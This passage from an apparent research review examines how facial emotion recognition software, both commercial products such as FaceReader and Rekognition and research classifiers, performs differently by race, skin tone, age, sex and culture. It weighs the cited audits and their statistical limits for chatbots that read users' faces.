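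All of these results are old. The 2024 article uses data from 2022 or earlier, if its audit is the one that The Star described in September 2022. Microsoft decided in June 2022 to drop emotion detection, according to Smith Brain Trust's *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022), so nobody can now repeat the Microsoft half of Rhue's original test. Amazon and Face++ still sell emotion labels, but they have had years to change their software, which may now be better or worse. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, still uses the 2018 finding as a worked example and names Microsoft as a provider.

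Between 2024 and 2026, nobody appears to have published a new test of whether a commercial service's results differ by race or skin tone. *Zero-Shot Evaluation of Commercial Software* (Salas Cáceres, Lorenzo Navarro and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a commercial product, FaceReader 9, but mainly to compare it with research classifiers. A company that wants to know whether the current version of Rekognition performs equally well for its Black and White customers would have to run its own test.

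### The vendor's own test of FaceReader

Noldus' *FaceReader FairFace Validation* reports a test of FaceReader 9 by ethnicity, using 86,744 images from FairFace, a collection of Flickr photographs that its makers balanced across seven groups. FaceReader finds the face, fits a model of 468 key points to it, and then classifies the expression. Noldus examined the first two steps, counting an image as usable if the software found a face and fitted the key points with a quality score of at least 0.5 out of 1.

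| Group | Images | No face found | Poor fit | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian | 10,795 | 0.8% | 15.4% | 83.8% |
| East Asian | 12,287 | 0.7% | 16.3% | 83.0% |
| Latino | 13,367 | 0.5% | 18.0% | 81.5% |
| Indian | 12,319 | 1.2% | 17.8% | 81.0% |
| Black | 12,233 | 1.1% | 20.3% | 78.6% |
| White | 16,527 | 0.9% | 21.6% | 77.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 9,216 | 1.3% | 23.3% | 75.4% |

(The shares with no face found are calculated from Noldus' counts. Its published figures are slightly higher because it divided by the number of usable images instead of by all of them.)

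About 25% of Middle Eastern faces were unusable in FaceReader, compared with 16% of Southeast Asian ones, because the software found no face or fitted its model poorly. Noldus removed these images before calculating that ethnicity accounts for only 0.9% of the variation in quality scores. It concludes from this figure that FaceReader models all faces equally, but the figure leaves out the difference in failure rates.

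FaceReader fitted Black faces slightly more often than White ones, so the table doesn't suggest that it has particular trouble with dark skin. Noldus did not adjust for differences in the photographs' resolution, lighting and camera angle, which may explain the differences between groups. The test is good evidence that FaceReader finds about 99% of faces in every group, but weaker evidence that it fits them equally well.

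Noldus' test contains no evidence about emotion labels. FaceReader calculated an expression for the faces, but Noldus left the results out of the analysis because nobody had controlled the expressions of the people in FairFace. Rhue's finding and Noldus' can therefore both be true, since software can place 468 points perfectly on a Black man's half-smile and still score it as angry. FaceReader showed a similar pattern in an independent test, *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, returning a result for every image but labelling East Asian faces less accurately than Caucasian ones.

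### Research classifiers on the same photographs

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, ran two research classifiers on FairFace, which has no emotion labels. One classifier was trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. From each classifier's output they drew up to 50 faces for every combination of race and predicted emotion, 2,650 in all, and checked by eye whether each person was smiling or neutral. They could then count how often a face labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous was in fact smiling or neutral.

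| Race, as judged by annotators | Negative labels on smiling faces | Negative labels on neutral faces |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

When the classifiers gave a White person a negative label, the face was smiling or neutral 56% of the time. The figure was 84% for Black people and 89% for Indian people. Middle Eastern people had about the same share of negative labels on smiling faces as White people, but 51.4% of their negative labels were on neutral faces. The differences from White people are statistically significant for every group on neutral faces, and for every group except Latino and Middle Eastern people on smiling faces.

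These are shares of the negative labels, so they resemble one minus the positive predictive value, not the false positive rate. That makes them relevant to a chatbot that soothes everyone with a negative label, but they also depend on how often each group shows negative expressions. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of negative expressions in every group and wrongly gives a negative label to 10% of the other faces. If 100 out of 1,000 people in group A show negative expressions, it produces 80 correct negative labels and 90 wrong ones, so 53% are wrong. If only 50 out of 1,000 in group B do, it produces 40 correct labels and 95 wrong ones, so 70% are wrong, even though the classifier has the same error rates for both groups.

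Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased classifier would produce the same share for every group, which is true only if the groups in FairFace frown about equally often. They don't report whether the groups do. Real differences in frowning could explain much of the differences in the table, but these are large enough that frowning probably doesn't explain all of them. The audit also drew similar numbers of faces for each predicted emotion, which gives rare labels more weight than they would have in use. The percentages are therefore better for comparing groups within this audit than for predicting how many of a chatbot's users would get a wrong label.

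The two classifiers are research models, so their results can't replace the missing test of FaceReader or Rekognition. Georgiou and colleagues report that the extent of bias varies with a model's design and training, and that the most accurate models are not necessarily the fairest. A developer therefore can't choose among research models by accuracy alone.

Khan and Stinson also looked at the training images. AffectNet and RAF-DB are supposed to consist of expressions "in the wild", but in random samples of about 380 images from each, they judged 46.5% of AffectNet's and 35.3% of RAF-DB's to be posed. They counted a smile as posed if the lips were parted and the corners raised but the cheeks were not. For other expressions, they looked for signs such as a recognisable actor, a plain studio background, or a direct stare into the camera under artificial light. These criteria are rough, because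 an unposed polite smile may not raise the cheeks, and an actor in a film still may have forgotten the camera. Still, if even a quarter of the images are posed, classifiers trained on them have learned from many faces that look unlike someone reading a chatbot's reply, and tests on similar images will overstate their accuracy for chatbot users.

Only 4% of the sampled images showed people with the darkest skin, too few for Khan and Stinson to test whether the annotators had labelled dark-skinned people more negatively. They therefore could not tell whether the classifiers' errors came from the labels or from a lack of examples.

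### Sorting faces by skin tone

Auditors who compare errors by skin tone have to decide who counts as dark-skinned, and that choice can change the result. For *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) trained a small research classifier on AffectNet and measured its errors by skin tone twice, sorting the same test images differently each time.

The first method is the individual typology angle (ITA), a common measure in this field. It uses a colour's lightness, $L^*$, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and its $b^*$ value, which runs from blue to yellow.

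$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right)\cdot\frac{180}{\pi}$$

Cabanas and colleagues classified skin as light if its individual typology angle (ITA) was above 55°, medium from 30° to 55°, and dark below 30°. Suppose a man's cheek has an $L^*$ of 60 and a $b^*$ of 15 in a photograph. His ITA is about 34°, so he is in the medium group. In slightly dimmer light, the values might drop to 55 and 14, which would lower his ITA to about 20° and put him in the dark group.

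The second method sorts mainly by lightness, with cut-offs at 67 and 37. It also uses hue, the angle between the red and yellow components of the colour. A face whose colour falls in a set range of browns counts as dark even if bright light has raised its lightness. This method would put the man in the medium group in both photographs, although someone near one of its cut-offs could still change groups.

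| Gap between skin-tone groups | Sorted by ITA | Sorted by lightness and hue |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| True positive rate | 0.091 | 0.106 |

The F1 score combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. The gap in F1 was 60% larger with the second method, though the classifier's predictions were the same. Cabanas and colleagues argue that the second method sorts people more accurately and so reveals a gap that ITA obscures. This is sound in principle, because if half the people in the "dark" group really have medium skin, including their results shrinks any difference between the groups.

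But the larger gap could also be noise. The second method classified only 52 of the 2,864 test images as showing dark skin, or about six or seven for each of the eight emotions. The true positive rate for anger in the dark group was 14% with ITA and 67% with the second method. One correct face in seven would give the first rate and two in three the second, so a handful of images may account for the whole difference. The classifier was also only 40% accurate overall, and a better one might have a different gap or none. *TrustSkin* is therefore more useful as a warning about measurement than as an estimate of how much worse classifiers do on dark skin.

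The warning also applies to audits that rely on human judgement. Khan and Stinson sorted faces with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how skin responds to sun. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that the scale's creator developed it for mostly white populations and that it represents darker tones poorly. The Monk scale represents darker tones better, but lighting, camera and background can still shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step. Cabanas and colleagues propose checking skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which measures the light a surface reflects. That would make the sorting more reliable, but an auditor would still need far more than 52 faces in the dark group.

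## Measured differences by age and sex

Commercial classifiers have shown clearer gaps by age than by race. In the main test of older adults, all four products did worst on the oldest faces. Gaps by sex are smaller and less consistent, and in some tests the software was more accurate for women.

### Older adults and four commercial products

*Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (Kim, Bryant and colleagues, 2021) tested Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft's Face service and Sighthound on FACES, a set of studio photographs of 171 adults, each posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face. The adults were young (19 to 31), middle-aged (39 to 55) or older (69 to 80). Kim and colleagues compared each product's label with the posed expression in 2019 and again in 2020.

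All four products were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older ones. Microsoft did best on young adults and Amazon on middle-aged and older adults, both by small margins. *Facial Emotion Recognition Analysis Based on Age-Biased Data* (2022) gives Amazon's accuracy in this test as 89% for young adults, 85% for middle-aged adults and 68% for older ones, so its error rate was about three times as high on older faces as on young ones. The average positive predictive value was also lowest for older adults. In the second year, some products had improved for particular groups, mainly those defined by sex.

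People also find older faces harder to read. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) calculated from the ratings supplied with the FACES photographs that people chose the intended emotion 85% of the time for young faces and 76% for older ones. Kim and colleagues write that human judges were at least 95% accurate, which would make the software look very poor. By Wang's figures, Amazon's software was slightly more accurate than the raters on young faces and less accurate on older ones. Its accuracy fell by 21 points between the two groups, compared with about 9 for the raters. The comparison is rough because the raters chose from six options and Amazon's software had a different list.

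Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the gap in FER* that the four products had particular trouble with older adults' angry and neutral faces. More detailed figures exist only for research classifiers.

### Calm older faces labelled sad or angry

Wang tested five published research classifiers on the same FACES photographs. The classifiers use three network designs (QCS, POSTER++ and NLA) and two sets of training photographs (AffectNet and RAF-DB). The last column of the table shows how much less often each classifier recognised a neutral face when the person was older.

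| Design and training set | Accuracy, young | Accuracy, older | Fall on neutral faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCS, AffectNet | 92.0% | 78.2% | 62 points |
| POSTER++, AffectNet | 89.2% | 77.5% | 61 points |
| QCS, RAF-DB | 77.7% | 62.6% | 5 points |
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 74.3% | 60.7% | 14 points |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 61.5% | 46.8% | 9 points |

The two classifiers with the highest overall accuracy on older adults were by far the worst affected by age on neutral faces. POSTER++ trained on AffectNet recognised 90.5% of young adults' neutral faces but only 29.8% of older adults'. It labelled 34% of the older neutral faces sad and 29% angry. If it performed the same on unposed faces as on these posed ones, a chatbot using it would treat about 63% of calm older users as sad or angry. Choosing a classifier for its overall accuracy on older adults would not have avoided this problem.

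The classifiers trained on RAF-DB mostly made different errors, missing fear, disgust and anger in older faces. A chatbot using one of them would more often miss that an older person was upset. All five classifiers recognised happiness almost perfectly at every age.

The AffectNet classifiers misclassified 56% of the older people's neutral faces that at least 90% of raters had recognised as neutral. Wang also tested whether lighting, cropping or the strength of the expression explained the overall age gap, but the gap persisted in every case.

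Gaya-Morey and colleagues found the same problem with three other network designs that they trained on AffectNet. All three often labelled older adults' neutral faces sad or angry and confused their sadness with disgust. A quirk of one design is therefore unlikely to be the cause. But this isn't fully independent confirmation, because the researchers used the same training set and took all their older faces from FACES. The findings on commercial products also come from FACES, so most of what is known about errors on older faces comes from posed studio photographs of the same 57 people.

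### Wrinkles, movement and training

Ageing can leave marks on a resting face that look like parts of an expression. The corners of the mouth may turn down and the eyelids may droop, as in sadness, and folds between the brows can resemble a frown. *What Facial Appearance Reveals Over Time* (Adams, Garrido and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment that applied identical expressions to computer-generated young and old faces. Raters saw a less clear mixture of emotions in the old faces, and more anger and fear in the old neutral ones. Since the expressions were identical, the signs of age must have caused the difference.

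In an older study, raters gave negative labels to more than 60% of older people's neutral faces, including 15% for sadness and 11% for anger. Because the raters had to choose an emotion and had no "neutral" option, the figure overstates how often people would misread such faces in ordinary life.

Adams and colleagues photographed 30 people aged 65 to 94 and 30 aged 20 to 30, and had them report their positive and negative feelings on a standard questionnaire. The two age groups did not differ significantly, and both reported much more positive feeling than negative. Older women whose neutral faces looked more positive to raters also reported more positive feelings. This link concerns general disposition, so it is of little use to a chatbot inferring whether a user is annoyed at a given moment.

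Wang argues that the results for the five classifiers contradict the wrinkle explanation. Part of the evidence comes from a simple classifier that used only the positions of 68 points on the face and could not detect wrinkles. Its accuracy still fell from 87.1% on young faces to 78.8% on older ones, so older people must also move their faces somewhat differently when they pose. This is good evidence about expressive faces but little evidence about neutral ones, because the classifier measured how far the points had moved from their positions in the same person's neutral photograph and did not label neutral faces.

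Wrinkles can't fully explain the lower accuracy even on neutral faces, because the classifiers trained on RAF-DB lost far less accuracy on the same wrinkled faces. More likely, wrinkles look like a frown, and a network's training determines whether it classifies them as one. Saakyan and colleagues found that emotion datasets include few people over 65, which gives networks few chances to learn the difference.

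Wang tested the role of training more directly by keeping each network's features unchanged and retraining only the last step, which turns features into scores. Training this step on photographs of young people left accuracy 11 to 21 points lower on older faces than on young ones. Training it on photographs of 36 older people reduced the gap to about 4 points or less. The features therefore already contained enough information to distinguish wrinkles from frowns. An equal mix of young and older people gave most of the benefit. Wang trained and tested on FACES, so it is uncertain how well retraining the last step would work on webcam images.

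Gaya-Morey and colleagues reduced the gap by giving pictures from rare groups more weight during training. AffectNet doesn't record age, so they estimated it with software that is typically wrong by about five years. They then weighted each picture of expression $s$ and age group $a$ by

$$w_{s,a} = \frac{N_{\min}}{N_{s,a}}$$

where $N_{s,a}$ is the number of pictures with that combination and $N_{\min}$ is the number in the rarest combination. If the rarest combination had 100 pictures and there were 20,000 happy young adults, each happy young adult would count for 1/200 as much as a picture from the rarest combination. With their best network, this raised the F1 score for older adults from 0.753 to 0.814. The score for other adults rose slightly, from 0.845 to 0.852, and the score for children fell from 0.781 to 0.770. Most of the improvement for older adults came from neutral faces.

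### FaceReader and other tests with smaller age gaps

Adams and colleagues used a separate FaceReader model, offered by Noldus for older faces, on their older group. The average "neutral" score was 0.76 for older men and 0.80 for older women, compared with 0.83 for young men and 0.86 for young women. The differences by age were not statistically significant, but with only 30 people in each age group and widely varying scores, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap. An expert had picked the most neutral frame from each person's video. The result suggests that software adjusted for age can handle clearly neutral older faces, but a chatbot would have to know or estimate the user's age to choose the right model.

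Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, tested FaceReader 7 on real rather than posed expressions. They applied painful heat to the legs of 20 younger people (average age 26) and 20 older people (average age 52). They then compared FaceReader's output for 400 five-second clips with trained coders' records of which facial muscles moved.

FaceReader detected only about a third of the muscle movements the coders had recorded, and only 43% of the movements it reported matched theirs. It did slightly better on the younger group on all three measures, but the only statistically significant difference was in the share of reported movements that were correct (p = 0.022). That difference would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Most of the "older" people were middle-aged, and the test did not cover emotion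 labels.

FaceReader's detection rate differed much more between posed and real expressions than between age groups. In earlier studies of expressions posed mostly by young actors, it detected about 75% of facial movements.

*EmotioNet Challenge* (2017), a competition between research algorithms, reported no significant differences by age or sex. One entry recognized emotions with about 94% accuracy in people under 20, people aged 20 to 39 and people aged 40 or over. But the last group combined people in their forties with people in their eighties, so errors on the oldest people would hardly have changed the average if there were few of them.

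### Children

In *A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems with Respect to Algorithm Performance*, Bryant and Howard (2019) tested eight commercial products on about 2,600 face photographs of children aged 2 to 17, drawn from five collections. They ran the tests between May and July 2018.

Human raters recognised each of the six emotions in these pictures more than 80% of the time on average. No product reached that level on more than two of the six. This comparison favours the raters, because Bryant and Howard kept only pictures on which most raters chose the intended emotion. Still, some products missed many expressions. Affectiva recognised an average of 48.9% of the pictures for each emotion and returned no result for 15% of all pictures. Microsoft's product was always right when it labelled a face "fear", but it recognised only 16.5% of the frightened faces.

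It is less clear whether the software was worse on children than on adults. Sighthound averaged 62.1% on the children, compared with 76.1% in an earlier study of adults, but Microsoft averaged 59% on the children and 61.3% on the adults. The pictures of adults came from other collections, so even Sighthound's gap may partly reflect harder pictures of children. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (Gaya-Morey et al., 2025) describes a later test of FaceReader on 80 artificial faces in four age groups. The software's labels agreed well with human judgements for most age groups but not for children.

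The research classifiers that Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained often labelled sad and angry children as neutral, and neutral older adults as sad or angry. If a commercial product made the same errors, a tutoring chatbot that relied on it would carry on as normal with a frustrated child, and a bank's chatbot would console an older customer who had only asked about opening hours.

### Sex

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested whether products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai could tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 each of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Half the pictures showed a smile. The results date from October 2019.

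| Product | Accuracy on smiles | Women minus men | Lighter minus darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 79.9% | +4.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Amazon | 94.2% | +9.0 points | −0.8 points |
| Clarifai | 56.2% | −1.3 points | +0.1 points |

Amazon's and Microsoft's systems were both more accurate on women. Since the test had equal numbers of men and women, Amazon's figures imply error rates of about 10% for men and 1% for women. Clarifai's gaps were tiny, but its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from random guessing for every group, so the small gaps don't show that it worked equally well for everyone.

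Smile detection is much simpler than choosing an emotion label, and these figures don't separate missed smiles from false detections. If Amazon's software missed men's smiles, a chatbot would sometimes fail to detect that a man was pleased, which rarely matters. Reporting smiles on unsmiling men could be more serious, because the chatbot might respond cheerfully to someone who was upset.

Kyriakou and colleagues tested whether emotion scores from Amazon, Microsoft and Google reflected stereotypes of women as happier or sadder than men. They compared the "happy" scores of men and women who were posing happiness, and the "sad" scores of men and women with neutral faces. Neither comparison supported the stereotypes in any of the three services. The neutral-face comparison is more relevant to a chatbot, and it included enough faces (380) that a large sex gap in "sad" scores is unlikely.

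A larger set of photographs did show a sex difference on neutral faces, but part of it may reflect real differences in expression. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), a study of software that identifies people, tested Amazon's emotion labels on photographs of people who were supposed to look neutral. Amazon's software labeled 91.8% of the men's pictures and 86.3% of the women's as neutral. When the researchers looked at the pictures that Amazon or Microsoft had not labeled neutral, they found that many of the faces were indeed not neutral. Counting all of these pictures as errors would therefore exaggerate the number of errors, and possibly the gap between men and women.

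Results from research classifiers are just as mixed. Domnich and Anbarjafari (2021), in *Responsible AI*, trained six networks and found a sex bias in only some of them. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Predictive Algorithms using eXplainable AI* (2022), a network often misclassified men's sadness as anger but was less accurate at recognizing fear in women. Such differences can come from training pictures that pair one sex with particular emotions, and may also come from face shape. Adams and colleagues describe a model that used only facial measurements and rated neutral male faces as more similar to anger, and less similar to happiness, than neutral female faces. The same model rated White faces as more similar to anger than Black or Korean faces, so face shape doesn't explain why Face++ gave Black basketball players higher anger scores.

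### Combinations of age, sex and race

An average for women or for darker-skinned people can hide a difference within the group. In Raji and colleagues' smile test, Microsoft's system was 8 points more accurate on lighter-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The averages in the table imply that it was only about 1 point more accurate on darker-skinned women than on darker-skinned men. Amazon's gap between women and men was about the same size at both skin tones, and its system was most accurate on darker-skinned women and least accurate on lighter-skinned men.

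That order doesn't hold for other tasks. When the same two products estimated the celebrities' ages, both did worst on darker-skinned women, scoring about 29 points below the best group. A good result on one face-analysis task is therefore not evidence that a vendor's emotion labels are fair.

Kim and colleagues found that sex did not account for the age gap in the four commercial products. But none of these studies of emotion labels reports results for age and race together, so the published results can't rule out that errors on older faces and errors on dark skin add up. If they do, older Black users could face higher error rates than the figures for either group suggest.

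## Differences across cultures, and what an expression says about a feeling

FaceReader labels emotions less accurately on East Asian faces than on Caucasian ones, even with the face model that Noldus supplies for East Asian faces. Li, Yeh and Huang measured this gap in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (2023). They also tested DeepFace, an open-source package that many researchers use. Both programs were least accurate on anger and sadness. The reason is less clear, because the photographs differed in more than the ancestry of the people in them.

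### The cross-race test

The researchers used four collections of studio photographs in which people posed assigned emotions. Two show Caucasian adults and two show Taiwanese people. One of the Taiwanese collections has 29 professional performers, and the other has 61 people, 41 of them older adults. To exclude unclear pictures, the researchers began with the 262 on which the human ratings agreed completely. FaceReader correctly labelled 85% of the East Asian faces and 100% of the Caucasian faces. DeepFace correctly labelled 71% of the East Asian faces and 87% of the Caucasian faces.

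They then lowered the requirement to 90% agreement, which left 706 pictures, enough to compare four emotions.

| Emotion | FaceReader, East Asian | FaceReader, Caucasian | DeepFace, East Asian | DeepFace, Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 95.5% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |
| surprised | 93.2% | 100% | 65.2% | 68.2% |
| angry | 64.7% | 98.2% | 61.8% | 85.7% |
| sad | 58.7% | 100% | 47.8% | 79.1% |
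| all four | 89.0% | 99.6% | 76.5% | 87.1% |

The bottom row understates FaceReader's gap because happy faces, which are easy to recognize, made up 58% of the East Asian pictures but only 41% of the Caucasian ones. If both sets had the Caucasian set's mix of emotions, FaceReader would have got about 81% of the East Asian pictures right, and the gap would have been 18 points instead of 11.

A chatbot relying on these labels would more often miss anger or sadness in an East Asian user's face. The test can't show whether it would also apologise more often to calm East Asian users, because the researchers left out neutral faces. The Taiwanese collections had no suitable ratings for them.

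The paper's title refers to measurement invariance, the property that a given score means the same thing in every group compared. For emotion labels, this requires that

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{expression}, \text{group}) = P(\text{label} \mid \text{expression})$$

Two people with the same expression should be equally likely to get a given label, whichever group they belong to. FaceReader fails this requirement for sadness, since it recognised 59% of the sad East Asian faces and all the sad Caucasian ones. Suppose a company films 100 sad-looking customers in Taipei and 100 in Stockholm. At these rates, FaceReader would label 59 faces as sad in Taipei and 100 in Stockholm, and the company might conclude that its Taiwanese customers were happier.

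Li and colleagues conclude that measurements of happiness are accurate and invariant across races, so researchers can still use them to compare cultures. This is nearly true of FaceReader, which missed 12 of 268 happy East Asian faces and none of 98 Caucasian ones, but it overstates the accuracy of DeepFace, which missed 30 of 261 happy East Asian faces and none of 98 Caucasian ones. Still, a chatbot that reacted only to smiles would treat the two groups much more equally than one that reacted to anger.

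### Face shape, habits of expression, or the photographs

Li and colleagues doubt that bone structure causes the gap. Caucasian faces tend to have more prominent features than East Asian ones, and men's faces more prominent features than women's. If prominent features made expressions easier to recognise, the software should have done better on men, but it was equally accurate for both sexes. This argument rules out only one effect of face shape. A network trained on many men and women but few East Asian people could have learned to allow for differences between the sexes but not for differences in, say, eyelids. The researchers think the likely cause is a shortage of East Asian faces in training.

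The photographs account for part of the gap. FaceReader correctly classified 92.8% of the Taiwanese performers' expressions but only 78.3% of those in the other Taiwanese collection. On angry faces, its accuracy was 89.5% for the performers and 33.3% for the others. Accuracy differed more between these two collections than between the performers and either Caucasian collection, so ancestry can't be the only factor.

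Age is one likely reason FaceReader was less accurate on East Asian faces. It correctly identified the emotion in about 92% of the younger East Asian faces and 77% of the older ones, and the Caucasian collections contain no older adults. But if the comparison includes only younger East Asian people, and gives the four emotions the same weight as in the Caucasian pictures, FaceReader's accuracy is still only about 88%, compared with 99.6% for the Caucasian pictures.

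Another problem is that agreement among raters was calculated differently across the collections. For each of the two Caucasian collections, it was based on the choices of more than 270 raters. For the Taiwanese collection with the older adults, it was based on four averages, one for each combination of the raters' sex and age group. Many raters could have disagreed about a picture without any of the four averages showing it, so some of the pictures FaceReader got wrong may have been ambiguous to people too.

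Leaving that collection out removes most of the gap for anger, where FaceReader was right about 17 of the 19 performers. A gap remains for sadness, where FaceReader recognised 24 of 34 performers, compared with all 43 Caucasian faces.

Comparing different expressions on the same faces helps separate the effects of face shape from those of habits of expression. Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019) made this comparison with 65 Japanese volunteers in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*. They first asked each person to show the face they would normally make in six situations, such as smelling kitchen rubbish or opening a seemingly empty box and having a kitten jump out. They then asked the same people to copy photographs of standard expressions, and analysed both sets of faces with FaceReader's East Asian model, calibrated to each person's neutral face.

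When the volunteers copied the photographs, FaceReader scored the intended emotion highest for all six. When they made their own expressions, it clearly did so only for happiness and surprise. The angry and sad faces scored about as high for "neutral" as for the intended emotion. For the frightened faces, happiness was the only emotion that scored significantly lower than fear. FaceReader can therefore recognise a standard expression on a Japanese face, but the volunteers didn't make that expression when left to themselves.

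The experiment had no Western group, so it is less certain whether this is a cultural difference. Sato and colleagues describe similar experiments with drama students in Canada, laypeople in Italy and professional actors in Germany, which also found only some of the predicted movements. These results may mean that few people anywhere make the standard faces unprompted.

### What a separate East Asian model can fix

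In Noldus' own small test, the East Asian model was only slightly more accurate than the general one. Li and colleagues found a gap even though they used the East Asian model for the Taiwanese faces and the general one for the Caucasian faces. They did not try the general model on the Taiwanese faces, so their test doesn't show how much the East Asian model helped.

A chatbot would also need a way to choose between the models. It could ask users about their ancestry, which would be strange in a routine conversation, or guess it from their faces, which would add another classifier with its own errors.

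Noldus also offers continuous calibration, which tracks a person's average expression during a session and uses it as the baseline. This needs no information about groups. It could correct for a resting face that looks slightly angry, but it can't help a network recognise an unfamiliar way of showing anger. If a user were annoyed throughout the session, the software would gradually treat the annoyance as normal for that person.

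Software may carry over to other cultures more easily if it only has to tell pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. *Automatic analysis of facial expressions in an advertising test with Chinese respondents* (Dieckmann, Unfried and colleagues, 2017) tested EMO Scan, a market-research system that estimates valence, on 209 people in Shanghai. A webcam recorded the participants while they looked at 32 pictures, half of them pleasant (puppies, fireworks) and half unpleasant (a rat, a wrecked car). For 28 of the pictures, or 87.5%, the average score across all viewers moved in the right direction. The figure in an earlier German test was 75%, so the system seems to have worked at least as well in China.

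But averaging over 209 faces cancels out most individual errors, and a chatbot has only one user's face to analyze. Individual scores were much less informative. After the analysis accounted for whether a picture was pleasant or unpleasant, a score 10 points higher predicted a rating only 0.05 points higher among viewers of pleasant pictures, on a scale from −5 to +5. It predicted no difference for unpleasant pictures. The system's developers ran this study, and their results support using the system on audiences in China, but not on single users.

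### Whether expressions are universal

If people everywhere show anger in the same way, a company could close the gap by training its software on more East Asian faces. If they don't, it would also have to change how it defines each emotion. For more than half a century, psychologists have argued about whether expressions are universal, and most commercial classifiers are built on the view that they are. FaceReader's categories, for example, come from the work of the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed that a few basic emotions each have an expression that people everywhere produce and recognise.

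Ekman's best-known evidence comes from Papua New Guinea. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes how he asked members of a preliterate group there to show how they would look in situations such as the death of a child. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised expressions that Americans had posed. The group had seen few Western faces, so learning from films or magazines is unlikely to explain the result.

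Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed this evidence and much later work in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, and disagreed. In most of the early studies, participants matched faces with words or stories from a short list. People agree much less when they can describe a face in their own words. Even with a list, they may be responding to something simpler than a particular emotion, such as how pleasant the face looks. In one later experiment, 54 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania heard a story about an emotion and chose a face to match it. They chose the expected face more often than chance only when the other face differed in how pleasant it looked. In another experiment, 65% of Hadza participants called a scowling face angry, but they often used the same word for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces.

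Both experiments concern what people see in faces. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces when they feel an emotion. The cases for and against universal expressions in those societies therefore both lack a large piece of evidence.

Rachael Jack's group at the University of Glasgow used computer-generated faces instead of posed photographs, which usually start from a Western idea of each emotion. In *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information* (Chen, Messinger and colleagues, 2024), 60 East Asian and 60 Western European participants each watched 2,400 of these faces make random combinations of movements. They named any emotion they saw and rated its strength. The researchers used the answers to work out which movements each group expected for each emotion, then tested whether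 a simple classifier trained on one group's expectations worked on the other's.

In the Glasgow experiment, it worked for happiness, surprise and sadness, failed for anger, and was less accurate for disgust and fear. East Asian participants recognised anger by a raised upper lip, which a standard Western coding scheme assigns to disgust. Software trained on Western labels could therefore label an angry East Asian face "disgusted". This fits FaceReader's poor recognition of East Asian anger, but not its poor recognition of sadness, which carried over well in the experiment. The experiment measured the expressions people expect to see, which may differ from the expressions angry people make.

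The evidence for shared expressions has also improved since Ekman. Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to identify expressions in recordings of real-world behaviour, and found that sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide (abstract reprinted in part in Bownds, 2020). This result depends on the software working about equally well on faces around the world, which the Taiwanese test gives some reason to doubt. Cowen also has a commercial interest in the question, as the founder of Hume AI.

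Two larger studies rely more on people's own reports and judgements. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* identified 28 patterns of facial movement with distinct meanings. Twelve of them, including those for anger, sadness and joy, had the same meaning in all six countries studied, and another nine had nearly the same meaning. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos. The reactions came mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan, who also reported what they felt. Their reports varied along 21 dimensions of feeling, and their facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. Similar movements went with similar feelings in all three regions, but many movements differed in intensity in Japan.

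These findings conflict less than they seem to. Two cultures can share a recognisable angry face but differ in which facial movements matter most, which could mislead a classifier that has learned only one version. Both sides have also moderated their positions. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro, who defend basic emotions, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression and that voice, posture and touch also carry emotional signals. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. On balance, smiles seem to be widely shared, and most people can tell a pleasant expression from an unpleasant one, but the evidence on anger is more divided.

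Cultural differences in how strongly people show emotion could cause errors even if software measured every facial movement perfectly. Dieckmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Japanese people showed anger and sadness less strongly than Westerners. Suppose a chatbot apologises whenever the score for "angry" passes 0.5. A Canadian user scores 0.6 and gets an apology. A Japanese user who is just as annoyed, but lowers his brow less, scores 0.4 and gets the standard reply. Both scores describe the faces correctly, and the error comes from assuming that a given score reflects the same level of anger in both users.

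### Eight commercial products on posed and spontaneous faces

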